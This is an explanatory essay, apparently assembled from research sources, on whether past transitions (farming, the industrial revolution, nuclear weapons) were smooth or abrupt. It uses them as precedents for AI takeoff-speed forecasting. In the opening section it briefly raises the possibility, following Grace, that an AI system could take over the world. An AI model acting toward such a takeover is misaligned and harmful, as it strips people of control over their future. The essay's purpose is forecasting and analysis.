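# Were past technological transitions smooth or abrupt, and does continuous progress mean slow change?

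## What "smooth", "abrupt", "slow" and "fast" mean

Farming, steam power, electricity and the computer each changed how people live and how much they produce. Historians and economists disagree about how suddenly these changes came. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) study this question because they want precedents for takeoff, their term for the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses nearly the same definition.

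Forecasters mostly want to use the precedents to estimate how much warning people would have, meaning how early they would notice that such a change had begun and how long they would then have to react. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give two main reasons why more time would help. Safety researchers could study the systems that actually pose the danger, whose form they can only guess at today. Public concern could also grow to the level of concern about climate change, which might bring hundreds of times as much work on the problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some responses, such as agreements to share power and the reform of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people begin before the rapid phase.

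The debate goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued about it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the coming of farming or industry, and Yudkowsky expected it to take a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived the gradual view in February 2018 with an essay called "Takeoff Speeds". On the same day, Katja Grace of AI Impacts announced a collection of arguments for expecting sudden progress. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) added that a small group or an AI system could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, though she thought a takeover was less likely without one. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later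 debated the question directly in a long written exchange.

### Jumps and pace

Much of this debate confuses whether progress has jumps with how fast it is. Progress is continuous when each step on a stated measure is small compared with what the earlier trend predicted. A discontinuity is a jump far above that prediction. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses the size of a jump in years. Suppose a quantity has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Pace can be expressed in calendar time or as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth.

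All four combinations occur, and the history of explosives includes two of them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that over about a thousand years explosives went from roughly half to roughly twice the strength of TNT by weight. That progress was slow and came in small steps. Then in 1945 came the first nuclear weapons, which were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That change was both abrupt and very fast.

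Progress can be abrupt and still be slow on average. The tallest human structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen. Then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres around 2650 BC, and its successors reached 146.5 metres about a century later. People built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years after that. Averaged over the whole record, growth was very slow, but the record contains one of the clearest jumps that Grace found.

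People most easily overlook the remaining combination, smooth and fast. Epidemics are a familiar example. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called the spread of Covid-19 a smooth process with locally predictable waves, and within a few months of the first reports most governments had closed their schools. He was making a different point, that a visible trend does not guarantee a response, and complained that regulators had kept to their usual leisurely pace. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also from Astral Codex Ten, compares smooth, fast change to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski safely.

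### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a century.

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with the level already reached, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In symbols:

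growth rate = s·y^B, with B above 0

Here y is the level, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B sets how strongly the level feeds back into growth. If B were 0, the growth rate would not depend on the level, and growth would be exponential. With B = 1, s = 0.02 a year and a starting level of 1, growth begins at 2% a year, reaches 4% once the level has doubled and 8% after the next doubling, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. A smaller B makes the acceleration gentler. At B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before.

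| Level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth: year in which it gets there | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic growth (B = 1): year in which it gets there | 0 | 25 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 46.9 |

The two quantities are equal in year 25. By year 47, the hyperbolic one has passed 16, while the other is still below 4. Neither path has a jump, although the hyperbolic formula gives an infinite level in year 50. No real quantity can become infinite, so real growth must depart from the formula before then.

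Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend heavily on the trend one assumes. The record sizes of Royal Navy ships of the line roughly followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. In that period the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the SS Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Grace writes that, by many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for some forty years. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.

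The same ambiguity applies to the idea that AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* grants that this feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if growth became fast enough soon enough, people living through it would find it hard to tell it from a discontinuity.

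### A jump in level and a change in growth rate

A quantity can jump once and then continue to grow at its earlier rate, or it can start growing faster without jumping. People call both of these a break, but they have very different consequences.

AI Impacts estimates that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Over three centuries, output would grow about sevenfold at the old pace and about 126-fold at the new one. This faster growth need not involve a leap in any single year.

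A jump and a change of rate often come together, and then the change of rate tends to matter more. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend. At about the same time, the record's average yearly gain rose from 16 miles per hour to 129. At the new rate, a gain as large as the jump took under two and a half years. Grace suspects this is common. Even the Pyramid of Djoser looks to her like the start of faster growth, though that growth soon stopped.

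### Measure, time scale and place

Whether a transition counts as smooth also depends on whether one measures capability, cost, use or total economic output. Nuclear weapons put energy per unit of weight about seven thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per unit of cost, on evidence it rates as weak. The steamship Great Eastern was a leap in capability, but there was little demand for it. It apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. Even a small change in the measure can reverse the answer. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, delivered a short message far sooner than the fastest ship could, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

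AI progress may turn out to be smooth only on a measure that nobody is watching. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same in both years. Total economic output could also stay on trend while a capability improves a lot. Yudkowsky argued to Christiano that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds almost nothing to output if approval and manufacture take as long as before.

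Time scale matters as much. World output over the last ten thousand years looks almost flat on a chart until it rises steeply at the end, but on a year-by-year chart of British output alone, the industrial revolution can look like ordinary smooth growth. Nearly any event looks continuous if examined closely enough. Yudkowsky points out that about an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, in Chicago, there was a pile that almost sustained one. An hour is too short to be useful as a warning, so this is a fair objection to treating the mere existence of a precursor as reassuring.

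Sparse records distort in the opposite direction, making a change in growth rate look like a jump. The figures for book production come only every fifty or a hundred years. Fifty years of growth at the faster, post-printing pace equal about 121 years at the old one, so the first data point after the change would be about 71 years ahead of the old trend. This matters more for older transitions, because their records are usually sparser.

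Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the area considered. The telegraph arrived suddenly on the Atlantic route in 1858, but people had been using it on land for years. Many local jumps add up to a smooth total when they happen at different times. Suppose a country has a hundred equal workshops, each of which doubles its output overnight when it buys a new machine, and five of them buy one each year. Every owner experiences an abrupt change, but national output rises by about 5% of its original level a year for twenty years. The national figures would show no break, and one workshop's books would not show how long the change took across the country.

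### "Slow" and "fast" takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He measured from when machines reach human-level intelligence to when they are radically superintelligent, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter. Because only duration matters, a perfectly smooth rise over two days would count as fast. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff of a few months fast and one of a few years slow, but Bostrom would call both moderate.

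In 2018, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling, and so on. AI Impacts applied this test to estimates of past world output and found only two apparent cases in which growth sped up too quickly to count as slow, both before 3000 BC.

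The test compares doublings with one another, so "slow" here means only that an intermediate stage comes first. The whole sequence can still be very quick. If world output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, the takeoff counts as slow, even though the economy becomes eight times as large in seven years. At today's pace, the same growth would take about 75 years.

Many people in the field have come to regret the word "slow". *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that policymakers will hear it as "a long way off", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. It also claims that a smooth takeoff would probably take less calendar time, because AI would contribute to AI research throughout, not only near the end. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar argument, that the curve for a gradual takeoff is higher at every point than the curve for a sudden one.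 Yudkowsky objects that this comparison treats the date at which superintelligence comes within reach as fixed, when that date depends on what is in dispute. In his own drawing, the gradual curve starts to rise earlier but peaks later. Without agreement on when superintelligence comes within reach, the shape of the curves doesn't establish that a "slow" takeoff is really faster.

Smooth progress can also fail Christiano's test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI's share grows steadily but starts so small that total output barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything. Christiano's reply gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. In the year of the first one-year doubling of total output, AI output rises from 100% of human output to 300%. Over the previous four years it rose from almost nothing to 100%,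 which together with some ordinary human growth doubles total output, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, total output would double within a year after rising by only about an eighth, and the takeoff would fail the test even though AI's own growth never jumped. Christiano conceded that a takeoff would probably count as fast under some ways of valuing output and slow under other plausible ones, depending mostly on how one values AI research done by AI.

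One commenter on *Slow takeoff is a terrible term* proposed dropping the paired words because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. Forecasters would instead name a starting point, an end point and a number of years. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, did this in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, and his figures show how much the starting point matters. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 50%, counting from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. When he counted only tasks in AI research and development, the chance fell to about 30%. He expected AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy, so a measurement based on the wider economy starts later, when the automation of AI research is already well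 under way.

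## Archaeological evidence: how long the change to farming took

Farming began independently in perhaps more than twenty parts of the world. The best-studied case is the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land running from the Jordan valley through Syria and southern Turkey to western Iran, where people domesticated wheat and barley between about 9700 and 6000 BC. There are no written records from this period, so archaeologists estimate the pace from charred grain, human bones and radiocarbon dates. Most now think wheat took two or three thousand years to change from a wild plant to a domestic one. A generation ago, many thought it had taken no more than a century or two.

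How long the change to farming took depends partly on which change is being timed. *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2014) uses "cultivation" for what people do to soil and plants, "domestication" for physical change in the plants, and "agriculture" for farming as a society's main livelihood. These can be thousands of years apart. People in eastern North America had domesticated several seed crops by about 2000 BC, but they did not shift from wild nuts to these crops until some two thousand years later. In northwestern Peru people ate a range of crops by about 6000 BC, around two thousand years before the first evidence of irrigation ditches there.

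### Scars, seeds and radiocarbon dates

A ripe ear of wild wheat falls apart by itself into small units of grain and husk, leaving a smooth scar at each break. A domestic ear stays whole until somebody threshes it, which tears it and leaves rough scars. Archaeologists call such ears non-shattering, and many treat this trait as the defining feature of a domestic cereal, because a plant that keeps its grain depends on people to sow it. They count the rough and smooth scars among the remains from a village to estimate how far its crop had changed.

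This count shows when the ears of the cereals changed, but people may have sown wild-type cereals for centuries before then. A low share of rough scars is also weak evidence of domestication, since about 10% of the scars in modern wild barley are rough. The remains come from settlements, so they may not match what grew in the fields.

Domestic seeds are also larger, usually by 20–60% in breadth or thickness. Size is easy to measure but unreliable for timing domestication. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, a study of early farming in northern China, points out that the shift to non-shattering ears ends when it reaches 100%, whereas grain size often keeps changing afterwards. Growing conditions also affect size. In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) measured 228 barley grains from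 two sites in southern Jordan, Sharara and el-Hemmeh. At el-Hemmeh the average grain was 2.40 mm broad when the barley was still wild and 2.47 mm more than a thousand years later, when it was domestic. They used carbon isotopes to estimate how much water each plant had while its grain formed, and found that water accounted for about a quarter of the variation in grain size there, so a large grain may only mean that the plant grew on damp ground.

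Archaeologists track changes in population by counting radiocarbon dates. More people leave behind more charcoal and bone, so the number of dated samples from each century should rise and fall with the population. But older material has had longer to decay, and excavators date some kinds of site much more often than others. The curve that converts radiocarbon ages into calendar years also produces false spikes. Statistical corrections reduce these problems but don't remove them.

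### From two centuries to two millennia

The older view was that harvesting could domesticate wheat quickly. When people cut ripe wild wheat with sickles, ordinary ears drop much of their grain, while the rare mutant ears that hold together end up in the basket. If people then sow grain from the basket, the share of mutants grows every year. Hillman and Davies, who experimented with an early wheat called einkorn, concluded that domestication could have taken 20 to 200 years. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, note that Hillman and Davies therefore saw cultivation before domestication as a fairly short phase.

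How long the process takes depends on how large the mutants' advantage is. Suppose that each year non-shattering plants leave a fraction s more descendants than the others. In a plant that mostly fertilises itself, as wheat and barley do, the ratio of mutants to ordinary plants then grows by roughly that fraction a year, so:

years to go from 1% to 99% of the crop ≈ ln(99 × 99) / s ≈ 9.2 / s

With an advantage of 10% a year, the change takes about 92 years to complete. With 0.3% it takes about 3,100 years, and with 0.1% about 9,200. By this simple arithmetic, the change fits within Hillman and Davies's range only if the advantage is roughly 5% or more.

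Plant remains suggest that wheat was domesticated slowly. Tanno and Willcox examined 804 fragments of wheat ears from four ancient villages in southeastern Turkey and northern Syria, according to Science News' *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*. The oldest village had no domestic wheat, the next had a little, and the two youngest had progressively more. The oldest and youngest villages are nearly four thousand years apart. *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006), Tanno and Willcox's paper, reports that shattering wheat was still common in the fields about two thousand years after the first non-shattering ears appeared.

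Later work extended the method to other crops. In 2014, Fuller and colleagues found that the shift to non-shattering ears took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years. They also measured evolution in haldanes, where one haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Published rates for wild plants and animals average about 0.03, and the rates for domestication were generally similar. Many researchers had expected crops to evolve faster than wild species because people were doing the selecting.

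The pace varied. Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017), in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, gathered scar counts for rice, barley and two early wheats, and calculated how strong selection must have been to explain the differences between earlier and later sites. In rice, the yearly advantage of non-shattering plants was around 0.1% before 5500 BC and more than 0.3% between 5000 and 4500 BC, then fell as the process neared its end. In barley and the wheats, the advantage was greatest between 8500 and 7500 BC.

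The domestication of pearl millet in West Africa sped up in a similar way. According to *Transition From Wild to Domesticated Pearl Millet (Pennisetum glaucum)*, its grains became about 0.01% larger each year at first and about 0.04% larger each year after roughly 2500 BC. Even at the faster rate, they would have become only 2% larger in fifty years, too little for a farmer to notice.

Feedback between people and plants is one possible reason for a slow start. In *Human-Plant Coevolution*, Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues (2022) built a model in which growth in either population lets the land support more of the other, and the types of people and plants most useful to each other can spread. Under some settings, both populations end up far above their starting levels. But the model isn't fitted to archaeological data, so it shows only that such feedback could have driven the change.

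The slow curves also depend on treating separate sites as one evolving population. No known site lasted through the whole process, which took about 4,000 years, so Allaby and colleagues link different sites into chains. For wheat and barley, these sites are scattered over some 3.5 million square kilometres. If single villages changed quickly but at different times, their combined data could produce the same slow curve, as with the hundred workshops and their new machines. Tianluoshan, a rice-growing village in the lower Yangtze valley that was occupied for 300 to 400 years, provides a partial check. The share of domestic-type rice rose gradually there too.

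### The sequence in southwest Asia

Combining dates from Peleg and colleagues, Allaby and colleagues and Whitlam and colleagues gives roughly this order of events:

| Date (BC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 21,000 | Foragers at Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, gather wild wheat, barley and oats in quantity |
| About 11,000 | People at Abu Hureyra in Syria may be cultivating cereals, though Peleg and colleagues doubt it |
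| 9700–8700 | Villagers manage and harvest cereals that still have wild-type ears |
| 8500–7500 | Selection for non-shattering ears is at its strongest |
| 7500–6300 | Non-shattering ears become dominant across the Fertile Crescent |

If cultivation began around 9700 BC, domestic ears took about 2,200 to 3,400 years to become dominant. An earlier starting date would make the process longer.

The two Jordanian sites fit this order. Barley and emmer, an early wheat, were both still wild at Sharara (around 9250–9200 BC) and in the older settlement at el-Hemmeh (9400–8700 BC). Both were domestic in the later settlement at el-Hemmeh (7500–7000 BC). The weeds found with the early grain are typical of untilled ground, so people were apparently managing cereals without working the soil every year. Whitlam and colleagues suggest that better growing conditions first made grains larger without any genetic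 change. In their account, people then relied more on cereals, which favoured non-shattering plants, and genes for larger grain spread only after that.

The two settlements at El-Hemmeh are about 1,200 years apart, so the ears themselves could have changed over that whole gap or within a few decades. The evidence for slow change comes from comparing many sites.

### An objection to the scar counts

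Peleg and colleagues argue that archaeologists have misread the scars. Emmer has two copies of the gene that makes its ears shatter, one from each of two ancestral species. If mutations disable both copies, the whole ear holds together. If a mutation disables only one, the upper half breaks up and leaves smooth scars, while the lower half stays on the stalk and leaves rough ones. The researchers bred wild emmer with a single mutation and confirmed this pattern under an electron microscope. They also found half-shattering plants in wild stands in northern Israel.

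A single plant can therefore produce both the "wild" and the "domestic" scars that archaeologists count. The proportions also depend on when people harvest, because the upper half of the ear falls first. In April 2021, after a few days of extreme heat, the researchers saw large stands on Mount Gilboa with only half their ears left. They conclude that scar counts cannot support the case for slow domestication.

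For emmer this is a serious problem, but the conclusion seems too broad. In barley and einkorn one mutation is enough to produce a non-shattering ear, and their scar counts also rise slowly. Peleg and colleagues mention partly shattering ears in wild einkorn and in crosses between barleys, so those counts are also open to doubt. Changes in harvest time should make the counts vary from year to year, but it is harder to see why they would produce a rise lasting two thousand years. Even if the counts were worthless, that would leave the speed of domestication unknown rather than show that it was fast.

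The genetics suggests a possibility between the two views, which is that emmer may have changed in two quick steps, with a long wait for the second mutation. In data averaged over many villages, these two steps could look like one slow rise.

More recently, Whitlam and colleagues partly answered the objection by using a stricter test for emmer, in which domestic scars look lifted from the stem when seen from the side and wild ones look flat. They found no lifted scars in the two early settlements. If the lower halves of half-shattering ears also leave lifted scars, half-shattering plants cannot have been common there.

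Ancient DNA provides a separate test of how quickly crops were domesticated. If early farmers had quickly bred a crop from a few unusual plants, its genetic diversity should have dropped sharply at the start. Allaby, Ware and Kistler (2018), in *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*, found no such drop in maize, barley or sorghum. This fits a slow process in large populations, but it is weak evidence about speed. The ancient barley they studied was only about 6,000 years old, thousands of years younger than the first domestic barley, so crossing with wild plants could have restored lost diversity in the meantime.

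### Did farming make populations grow faster?

Population matters here partly because estimates of prehistoric world output rest largely on population estimates. Farming came to Europe from outside, so researchers can compare each region before and after it arrived. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, using 101 cemeteries and 8,023 radiocarbon dates. From the skeletons, they calculated what share of the people who died at five or older were under twenty. The median share rose from 16% among foragers to 27% among farmers. That suggests a higher birth rate, because a population with many births contains many young people.

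The rise seen in the cemeteries lasted around 720 years. The radiocarbon dates also show rapid growth after farming arrived, followed within centuries by a collapse. But cemeteries cannot give a growth rate on their own, because they are small, often lack infants, and show births better than deaths. Radiocarbon counts usually give a forager camp and a farming village equal weight, although the village probably held more people. Downey and colleagues adjusted for villages holding two to eight times as many people as camps, and still found the boom and collapse.

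The central Mediterranean had a similar boom. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, used 5,263 radiocarbon dates from Italy and the surrounding islands. They found that the population grew from about 6100 BC, when farming arrived, to a peak around 5500 BC, then declined for about a thousand years. They also found that people had been getting shorter for thousands of years before farming, and that height fell faster around the time farming spread, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the whole loss of height to farming.

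Population growth could also come before domestication. In eastern North America, the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing quickly until 5,200 years ago, according to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016). People there domesticated plants only around 5,000 years ago.

Over longer periods, the effect of farming on population growth seems to disappear. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, analysed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago the population grew by about 0.04% a year, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. Published estimates gave about the same rate for Europe, where people were taking up farming during the period measured, and for Australia and the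 world as a whole.

This low average is consistent with the European booms, because a population that doubles in 70 years and then stays level for 1,630 also grows by an average of 0.04% a year. In Wyoming and Colorado, too, population rose and fell over shorter periods at more than ten times the long-run rate. Zahid and colleagues estimate that one extra birth for every 25 women would double the long-run rate. They infer that something, perhaps climate or human biology, kept births and deaths closely matched among both foragers and farmers.

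A lasting rise in population is harder to reconcile with their result, but their method might not have detected one. Their count for Wyoming and Colorado gives every date the same weight, which is normal practice. If farming villages held four times as many people as forager camps, such a count applied to Europe would not show the fourfold increase. The study is therefore good evidence that farming did not permanently raise the growth rate, but much weaker evidence about whether it caused a one-time rise in population.

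Radiocarbon dates can also miss short cycles of population growth and decline. The foragers whom anthropologists have studied in recent times often grew by 1–3% a year, a rate that would turn a hundred people into billions in under two thousand years. Repeated booms and crashes would explain why earlier forager populations didn't grow that large. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) tested whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such cycles. They simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, and added realistic dating errors. The resulting curve followed the long-term average and missed the cycles.

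Real foragers went through cycles like these. Tax records from Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland in the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries show growth of 1–3% a year, interrupted by crashes. The simulated dates did reflect sudden changes in the average population level, which happened when the environment became able to support more or fewer people. A lasting jump in population should therefore leave a trace if each site's share of the dates reflects its share of the people, but a boom and crash within a century may leave none.

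### Where farming began and where it arrived

Most of the world's foragers met farming as a complete system, with domestic crops, tools and people who knew how to use them. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, estimated how long the change took in three such places: eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu. In simplified notation, their model is:

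yearly change in foragers = g₁·H·(1 − H/K₁) − d₁·H·F

yearly change in farmers = g₂·F·(1 − F/K₂) + a·d₁·H·F − d₂·H·F

H and F are the numbers of foragers and farmers, and K₁ and K₂ are the most that the land can support. The growth rates are g₁ and g₂, and the second includes migration. The d terms are losses that result from contact, such as violence, disease or people moving away. The term with a adds foragers who take up farming. The researchers looked for values that reproduced the radiocarbon dates in each region and obtained these averages:

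| | Eastern Iberia | Kyushu | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until farmers outnumber foragers | 175 | 417 | 458 |
| Years until foragers disappear | 341 | 523 | 735 |

In the simulations for all three regions, farmers started at about a seventh of the foragers' numbers, a century before the earliest date for farming. The estimates rest on only 69 dates for Iberia, 58 for Kyushu and 102 for Denmark. The researchers also considered only outcomes in which farmers eventually prevailed. Even so, foragers remained at the end of the study period in more than half of the accepted simulations for Denmark.

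Farming took about two to five centuries to take over in these places, while the domestication of cereals in southwest Asia took more than two thousand years. The comparison is rough, because the first figure measures change in people and the second measures change in plants. But the gap is large, and a plausible reason is that farmers elsewhere had already domesticated the plants. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* found that population growth on Kyushu shifted markedly only about a century after the first rice farming.

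Evidence from crops supports the same conclusion. Einkorn grain size increased about ten times faster on Cyprus, where settlers had brought the plant, than on the mainland, according to Fuller and colleagues. They suggest that isolation from wild einkorn may explain the difference. Farming experience probably sped up change as well. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) found in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* that crops which began as weeds in existing fields, such as rye, changed faster than the first cereals. They think people who already farmed probably selected these plants deliberately.

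Where farming arrived from elsewhere, the measured length of the change also depends on the starting point. Farming stopped spreading at Denmark's southern edge around 5200 BC and went no further for more than a thousand years. After about 4000 BC it spread rapidly as far as central Sweden. Danish foragers had farming neighbours for dozens of generations before the change reached them, so it was slow if measured from first contact but fairly quick once farmers arrived.

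Even the fastest of these transitions took longer than a lifetime. Farmers took about seven generations to outnumber foragers in eastern Iberia and about eighteen in Denmark, assuming 25 years per generation. A single valley could have changed much faster than the region around it, but radiocarbon dates are rarely precise enough to show that.

### Modern human behaviour

Archaeologists have had a similar argument about a much older change. People with modern skeletons lived in Africa at least 200,000 years ago, but art, ornaments and finely made bone tools became common in Europe only after about 45,000 years ago. The American archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago, in what archaeologists often call the "human revolution". He proposed that a genetic change in the brain caused this, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. Some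 AI forecasters similarly compare humans with chimpanzees to argue that a modest change in brains can have enormous effects.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in 2000, in a review called *The revolution that wasn't*. They argued that the supposed signs of the revolution, including blades, pigments, bone tools, fishing and long-distance exchange, had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and places. In their view, this gradual change in Africa looks abrupt in Europe because modern humans arrived there with most of these behaviours already developed. The change to farming was also gradual in one region and looked abrupt in another.

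Klein replied that the early African examples were rare and often poorly dated. He doubted, for example, that barbed bone points from Katanda in the Congo were about 90,000 years old. Engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos Cave in South Africa, about 75,000 years old, have since strengthened the case for gradual change. They do not rule out a later acceleration, since a behaviour can exist for a long time before it becomes common. Klein's proposed cause, a change in the brain's wiring, is hard to test because it need not alter the shape of the skull. Dates this old often have margins of error of several thousand years, so a change that took three centuries could look the same as one that took three thousand years.

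## Reconstructed output, wages and jobs: how sudden the British industrial revolution was

The industrial revolution usually means the changes in British industry between about 1760 and 1830, when factories, steam engines and spinning machines began to displace hand work. In 1769, James Watt patented a much better steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine. Most economic historians now think that economic growth sped up over a century or more, and that part of the acceleration came before the machines. Many historians used to describe these decades as a sudden leap in growth. Both views rest on indirect estimates, because nobody measured national output at the time.

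### Estimating output without official statistics

Western governments began to publish regular national accounts around the time of the Second World War. For earlier centuries, economic historians estimate what each part of the economy produced and add up the estimates. Stephen Broadberry of Oxford and four co-authors published the fullest British accounts in 2015. The accounts cover every year from 1270 to 1870, for England alone before 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards.

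Broadberry (2022) describes the team's method in *British Economic Growth and Development*. They calculated crop output by multiplying the acres under each crop by the yield per acre. Their figures come from manor accounts for 1270 to 1492, inventories of farmers' estates for 1553 to 1720, and farmers' own account books after that. For the gap between 1492 and 1553, they estimated how much food people would have bought at the wages and prices of the time. In industry, they estimated woollen cloth output from export records, iron output from the number and capacity of working blast furnaces, and book output from the number of titles published. To combine the sectors into one total, they started from each sector's share of the economy in 1841 and worked backwards, recalculating the shares about every fifty years.

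Some of these choices could make growth look smoother than it was. For example, the team assumed that housing and domestic service grew at the same rate as the population, so those two series cannot show any gain in output per person.

Another method is to add up wages, rents and profits, which in principle gives the same total because everything the economy produces becomes somebody's income. But old records usually give a daily wage and not the number of days worked. If a labourer's daily wage stays the same while his working year lengthens from 200 days to 300, his income rises by half, but a series based on daily wages leaves out the gain. The economic historian Gregory Clark assumed a constant working year, and his estimates put incomes during the industrial revolution no higher than four centuries earlier. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (2020), Broadberry rejects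 Clark's series as a guide to long-term growth because of this assumption. Later research that compared daily wages with yearly contracts supports him, although historians still disagree about how much the working year lengthened.

### Why cotton and iron decide so much

In 1982 the economic historian C. Knick Harley published a new index of British industrial production. By his figures, between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew about 23-fold, iron output about 4.5-fold, and the output of most other industries between 1.4-fold and 3-fold. The growth of industry as a whole therefore depends on how large cotton and iron were in 1770.

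Suppose, for simplicity, that all other industries exactly doubled their output over those 45 years:

| Share of industry in 1770 (cotton and iron each) | Growth of total industrial output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% a year |
| 6% | 2.8% a year |
| 12% | 3.6% a year |

Harley argued that the German economist Walther Hoffmann had made a mistake of this kind in an earlier index. Hoffmann had no records for many industries and assumed that they grew at the average rate of those he could measure. This doubled the effective weight of cotton and iron, from about 6% each to about 12%. Hoffmann's index showed industrial growth accelerating around 1770. Harley pointed out that cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing even in the 1840s. Milling, brewing, leather and the older textiles brought in more income and changed much less.

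Better records would not fully settle the weights, because prices also changed. Harley calculates that the real cost of making cotton goods was about six times as high in 1770 as in 1841. Each extra yard of cotton therefore adds much more to total output at 1770 prices than at 1841 prices, which makes industry seem to grow faster. Neither estimate is wrong, and economists call the discrepancy the index-number problem.

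### From "take-off" to gradual growth

The American economist Walt Rostow gave the best-known account of a sudden change in 1960. He argued that a developing economy's growth accelerates within two or three decades and then becomes normal, and he compared this to an aeroplane's take-off. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

Two years later, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first national accounts for the period. They thought growth had begun slowly in the late seventeenth century, but their figures showed a strong acceleration from the 1780s. At its fastest, total output grew by about 3% a year and industrial output by about 4%. They estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830.

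Harley's index lowered these rates considerably. He estimated that industrial output grew by 1.5–1.7% a year from 1770 to 1815 and by 2.9–3.3% from 1815 to 1841. This implied that national income per person grew by only about 0.3% a year in the earlier period and 0.9% in the later one.

Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian, reached similar conclusions in 1985. He estimated that productivity in the whole economy grew by 0.2% a year between 1760 and 1801, 0.7% between 1801 and 1831, and 1.0% between 1831 and 1860. Cotton may have produced half of the productivity gains in manufacturing. In 1992 Crafts and Harley estimated that industry grew by 1.5% a year up to 1815 and 3.0% from then until 1841.

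Lower estimates of growth during the industrial revolution make it less abrupt and move part of the growth into earlier centuries. Historians know output in the mid-nineteenth century fairly well. If the economy grew towards that level more slowly than Deane and Cole had estimated, Britain must have been richer in 1750 than they believed.

### Can averages hide a revolution?

In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, Berg and Hudson (1990) argued that Crafts had failed to find the industrial revolution partly because his data were poor and partly because he was looking for the wrong thing.

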